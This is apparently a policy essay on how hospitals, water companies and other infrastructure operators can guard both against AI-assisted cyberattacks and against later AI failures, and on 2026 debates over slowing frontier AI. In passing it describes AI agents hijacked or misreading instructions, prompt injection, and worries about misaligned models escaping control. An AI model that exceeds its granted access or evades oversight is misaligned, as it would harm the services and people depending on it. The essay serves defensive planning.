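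An organisation can take some precautions without ranking current attacks against later risks. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes the best current practice for AI agents as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. A water company can do this without first working out whether an attacker or a malfunction is more likely to cause the misbehaviour.

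### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

Multiplying probability by loss can lead to absurd results. Suppose someone tells a government that an AI project has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of destroying $100 quadrillion of future wealth. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the government hesitates, that person can double the expected loss by doubling the claimed damage. Nobody can measure whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In a later story by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

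A hospital can mostly avoid letting tiny chances of huge losses dominate its decisions, because it can't lose more than it has. If everything it owns and does is worth $500 million, a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of losing it all justifies spending only 50 cents a year. Governments and AI companies have no such limit, since their decisions could affect everyone. But when told that a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying civilisation, they can ask for a reason to believe that claim over its opposite. Cancelling the project might have the same chance of preventing a discovery that would save civilisation, and without evidence for either claim the two cancel out.

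Price answers that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are much larger than this. Even the lowest median in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 0.08 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030, is roughly one in 5,600 a year. The Dutch have built sea defences to withstand something less likely, a storm they expect once in 10,000 years.

But Dutch engineers have long records of storms, while the survey figures are opinions. For AI, the lack of measurement is a stronger objection than the fact that the numbers are small. An organisation still can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. *GAUGE* points out that any published deadline for replacing encryption implies a judgement about how likely someone is to break the old encryption first. Similarly, a hospital that spends nothing on fallback capacity is acting as if a long AI failure were very unlikely.

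It may be easier to start with the cost of a precaution and calculate how likely the later risk must be to justify it. For example, if keeping up manual skills costs $200,000 a year and would save $40 million in a long AI failure, it is worth the money whenever the yearly chance of that failure is above 0.5 per cent. Managers may never agree on an exact probability, but they might agree on whether it is above that figure.

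Cryptographers have prepared for a danger that they couldn't measure. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that somebody would break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. Other specialists at about that time thought that a quantum computer able to do this was at least a century away. Governments started developing replacements anyway. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new AI-assisted attacks on cryptography, though none affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought that the timing of AI's progress in this area could hardly have been better, because the world was already changing its encryption.

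This is a single case, chosen with hindsight, and people tend to forget expensive preparations for dangers that never arrived. Still, the new encryption was designed to resist quantum computers, but it was ready when AI exposed weaknesses in the old encryption.

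## Which protections help against both, and where do they conflict?

Several ordinary measures protect against both cyberattacks and AI failures, usually because they limit how much damage a computer can do, whatever the cause. Other protections reduce one danger but increase the other.

### Limiting the damage from any cause

A water company can put its pump controllers on a network that its office computers can't reach. An intruder who steals an office password then can't command the pumps, and neither can an office AI agent that misunderstands its instructions. The company can still send pump readings out through a one-way link, a device that physically carries data in only one direction. But companies keep adding connections. The American Security Project notes that cloud services made infrastructure operators more efficient, but that each new service gave attackers more places to attack.

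A company also has to know that the separation works. In May 2021 criminals broke into the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast. The company still shut down the pipeline for five days as a precaution.

Organisations can also practise least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Suppose a hospital holds 40,000 patient records and uses an AI agent to confirm tomorrow's 60 appointments. If the agent can open only those 60 patients' records, a criminal who hijacks it can steal at most 60, and a malfunction can corrupt at most 60. The criminal who hijacked an AI company's testing system in 2026 gained much wider access because that system held keys to several providers' models. The main drawback of least privilege is that somebody has to set the permissions and keep them up to date. An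 agent with narrow permissions also fails at tasks nobody foresaw, so managers will be tempted to widen its access.

Practising manual operation shortens the outage that follows an attack or a malfunction, though it doesn't prevent either. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies sent staff to the substations to switch the supply back on by hand, and restored it within about six hours. The same skill would have been just as useful if faulty software had opened the switches.

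Practising without AI can harm patients as well as take up staff time. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than those without it. A unit that screens 100 women a day and works without AI one day a month would therefore find one or two fewer cancers a year. It could avoid most of this harm by having radiologists read the scans unaided on those days and then check them with AI, though that takes longer.

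A second supplier helps when the first becomes unavailable, which can happen without any attack or fault. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The models came back on 1 July, nearly three weeks later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A European hospital that relied on one of them would have needed an alternative over a weekend. Another American company might have been a poor choice, since the government could have given it the same order. Keeping two suppliers means testing everything twice, and it gives attackers two products to search for weaknesses.

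Incident reporting lets one organisation's bad experience protect others. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records and find similar break-ins. Governments can share reports too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China. But organisations worry that a report will bring lawsuits or show attackers where they are weak. Existing rules also mostly cover cyberattacks. A 2022 American law directs CISA to require infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but a stuck sensor that misleads a water company's AI isn't a cyber incident.

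Finally, an organisation can introduce AI in stages and keep the ability to return to its old system. A water company might first log the AI's recommendations for three months while staff run the pumps as before, then let it advise them, and then let it control one pump out of six. Testers can look for prompt injection while the AI still has no authority. Even so, an AI that makes a serious error every 30 days on average has about a 5 per cent chance of making none in 90 days. The company therefore also needs to keep the old control program on a recently tested machine.

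The ratings in the table are judgements, because few researchers have measured these effects directly.

| Measure | Present attacks | Later AI failures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Strong protection for equipment | Moderate: does not restrain AI inside the control network | Less convenient remote work |
| Least privilege | Strong | Strong for agents, weak for bad advice | Staff time, less useful agents |
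| Manual practice | Shortens outages | Strong | Staff time, slower service on practice days |
| Second supplier | Weak, and may add weaknesses | Moderate, if the two fail for different reasons | Testing everything twice |
| Incident reporting | Moderate | Moderate, mainly for shared flaws | Legal and reputational risk |
| Staged introduction | Moderate for attacks on the AI itself | Strong while the way back still works | Running two systems |

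For an organisation that can manage only two of these protections, least privilege and manual practice look like the best choices, because they help whether the next problem comes from a criminal or from the organisation's own software.

### Services without a security team

Even cheap measures need someone to carry them out. On 27 August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, announced a 100-day project to help small and rural operators that it calls "cyber-poor", meaning short of money, information or incentives for security (*IST Launches the Fragile Foundations Sprint to Confront AI Cyber Disruption*, 2026). It recruited volunteers from engineering, policy and the services themselves.

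The US government lists 55 "national critical functions". The project concentrates on a much shorter list of services that keep people alive, including electricity, water, medical care, emergency services and food. Its organisers think the operators of these services usually get the wrong security advice. Most security guidance comes from companies that serve big businesses, which worry mainly about keeping data secret, while a water company's main concern is keeping the water running.

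*Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) often suggests using less technology. An operator that can't protect a machine should consider disconnecting it, and could also hold a "Day Without Internet", a drill in which staff run the service manually. The project's organisers are also considering a subsidy for replacing equipment that its makers no longer support, and lists of questions for operators to ask their suppliers and insurers. The project is mainly about attacks, but disconnecting a machine and practising without it would also prepare an operator for an AI failure.

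The volunteers are also assessing less conventional ideas, some of which could be dangerous. The organisers cite BrickerBot, a program that disabled insecure devices on the internet even though many medical devices ran the same software. The project runs until 10 December 2026 and its findings will follow, so nobody knows yet whether its advice works.

### Fast defences and fading skills

Criminals using AI have taken control of a company's cloud systems within hours. A hospital with one security specialist probably could not stop such an attack at two in the morning. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* therefore urges every organisation to install AI defences that watch for attacks and repair weaknesses before an attacker can use them.

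To stop an intruder, such a system needs authority to disconnect computers and cancel passwords throughout the hospital. That authority conflicts with least privilege, and a fault in the system or an attacker who controlled it could close the hospital. The specialist also gets less practice at investigating intrusions, just as the radiologists get less practice at reading scans.

Even a good system is likely to make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly disconnects each device only once every ten years on average. A hospital with 5,000 devices would still have 500 wrong disconnections a year. A wrong disconnection is a nuisance for an office laptop but dangerous for a pump that delivers drugs to a patient. The hospital could let the system isolate laptops by itself but require a person's approval for anything attached to a patient. Waiting for approval would delay protection for the most important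 machines, so the hospital should separate them from the main network beforehand.

The institute's organisers expect that small operators won't install AI defences. Simpler equipment and fewer connections are more realistic for these operators and don't create a new dependence.

### Updating everything at once

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run its public hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, so automatic updates could have prevented much of the damage. But automatic updates can also spread faults, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Attackers can also hide malicious code in an update, as Russian spies did in 2020 with a SolarWinds update that up to 18,000 customers installed.

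Releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike now does, reduces the danger from a faulty update, but most customers wait longer for protection. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same program, and each update has a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing every computer that installs it. If the supplier updates all the hospitals together, it causes an average of one hospital outage per update. If it starts with ten hospitals and updates the other 990 a day later only if there are no crashes, the average falls to 0.01.

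The delay is worthwhile if attackers would break into only one unpatched hospital in 2,000 that day, because that means about 0.5 extra break-ins. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and would break into one in 100, the delay would cause about ten, and the supplier should update everyone immediately. This comparison treats a break-in and an outage as equally bad. A supplier might accept a few more break-ins to avoid closing 1,000 hospitals at once, since they could not then take one another's patients.

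As AI helps attackers exploit flaws sooner, suppliers will have less time to test security patches before releasing them. But updates to an AI model's behaviour are rarely as urgent. A hospital could accept security patches within a day and still test a new version of its scan-reading model for a month before using it.

### Who can switch a model off?

An open-weight model makes its users less dependent on their supplier. The Commerce Department's order would not have affected a hospital that ran one on its own computers in June 2026, and the hospital could keep using the model if the developer closed. However, the hospital would need money and skilled staff to run it.

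The same independence protects criminals who use open models. The two effects are hard to separate because both follow from the developer's inability to take a model back or cut off its users. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a long-running dispute over open-source AI between Amodei and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia.

Developers could partly resolve this conflict by publishing the weights of modest or specialised models and keeping the most dangerous ones closed. A hospital, for example, can read scans with a model that can't break into networks. This approach becomes less helpful as ordinary models improve, and the best open models are already only months behind the best closed ones.

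Customers of a closed model could instead ask its developer to leave a copy with a trusted third party, which would release it to them if the developer shut down. Software buyers have long used this arrangement, called escrow. But a stored copy of a frontier model would be a valuable target for thieves.

### Strong models for trusted defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model, which Goldstein describes as able to find more than 10,000 software flaws in networks thought to be highly secure. That month the company announced Project Glasswing, which *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* (National Law Review, 2026) describes as a coalition of leading technology and cybersecurity providers.

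Helping large companies first makes sense because when a software maker finds and fixes a flaw, every customer can benefit, including a rural clinic that has never heard of the project. But the clinic benefits only when it installs the patch, and its old or unusual equipment may come from a maker that isn't in the coalition. The clinic might then become the easiest target left for attackers.

The signatories of August's open letter on cyber defence asked for wider access to defensive models. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) reports that the security firm's advisers think the harder task is turning AI's abilities into practical readiness through training, partnerships and better basic security. This seems right for the smallest operators, which may have nobody to make repairs.

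Shared services could help more than individual access. Tech Policy Press reports that regional security centres in Arizona, Texas, Oregon and other American states already support public bodies and infrastructure operators for free, and that volunteer groups have deployed thousands of people. An AI company could vet one such centre instead of a hundred clinics. But money is a constraint, and Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Congress is considering whether to renew a programme that has provided $1 billion for state and local security projects. Sharing a centre also creates a risk, because an intruder there might reach all of its clients.

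### Slowing the frontier

Slower development of frontier models could reduce both dangers. Defenders would have longer to fix security flaws before attackers got stronger tools, and researchers would have longer to study misalignment. Slowing development is also the most disputed protection. The companies that slowed down would bear much of the burden, and it would be hard to check that their rivals had done the same.

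In July 2026, 1,134 people signed a letter asking the US government for a way to slow AI if necessary. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that they worked for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In September, in the essay that contained his botnet warning, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
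2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei doesn't want to stop training altogether. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling capable models from the weak ones of the time. They can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

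Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Within hours, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. But evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves. Franzen (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Anthropic's commitment did not require it to pause or reduce its training.

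David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. He objects to two requests in particular (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He says that suspending antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, would let the companies "form a cartel". He also rejects a government approval process, because he thinks product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products, already requires them to be careful. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

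Sacks is right that a company can slow down without anyone's permission. But a company that does so alone may lose its lead to a rival, which is why Amodei wants a joint limit. Liability works best when a court can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay, so it would be a weak deterrent against a disaster that cost more than the company was worth. Europe will soon provide some evidence of how well liability works. From 9 December 2026, its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

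In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A joint limit might help keep the leading company in front, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

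Many of the security professionals who spoke to Johnson prefer controls they already know, such as monitoring agents and restricting their permissions. They also complain about the lack of federal oversight and truly independent outside review. Amodei's first step partly addresses the complaint about review, so the sharper disagreement is about deliberately limiting the pace of progress. A company could adopt the familiar controls this month, without waiting for its rivals or Congress.

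### What had changed by December 2026

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check their controls, allow outside audits and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit the pace of development.

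Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-like access. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

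In its first major result, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders have to trust its judgement, and Sacks has questioned its independence.

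Anthropic took its first steps to slow its own work on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

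These delays are short. If a new frontier model appears about every four months, as Goldstein reports, 14 days is about 11 per cent of the cycle, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would be between half and three-quarters of it. Staff can also keep using the previous model while they wait, so the real slowdown is smaller. Even if every developer had delayed by six weeks, AISI's February trend implies that the hacking tasks the best model could handle on a given day would be only about 18 per cent shorter, which would make little difference to a hospital that needs more than a year to replace a scanner.

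A longer pause could also hold back defenders. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Parekh notes that its models did much of the finding. For this reason, the 14-day wait doesn't apply to safety and security work.

Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at frontier companies, along with a waiting period and limits on models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. Testers could block a company from training or releasing a model. Sacks had already attacked an earlier draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argues that the draft's training-compute threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies.

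An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning from June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that anyone who kept going while others paused could take the lead. According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The extra year or two he hopes for is longer than the lead he wants to protect. He would keep restricting exports of advanced technology to China while asking its government to cooperate on safety, but the government may not accept both.
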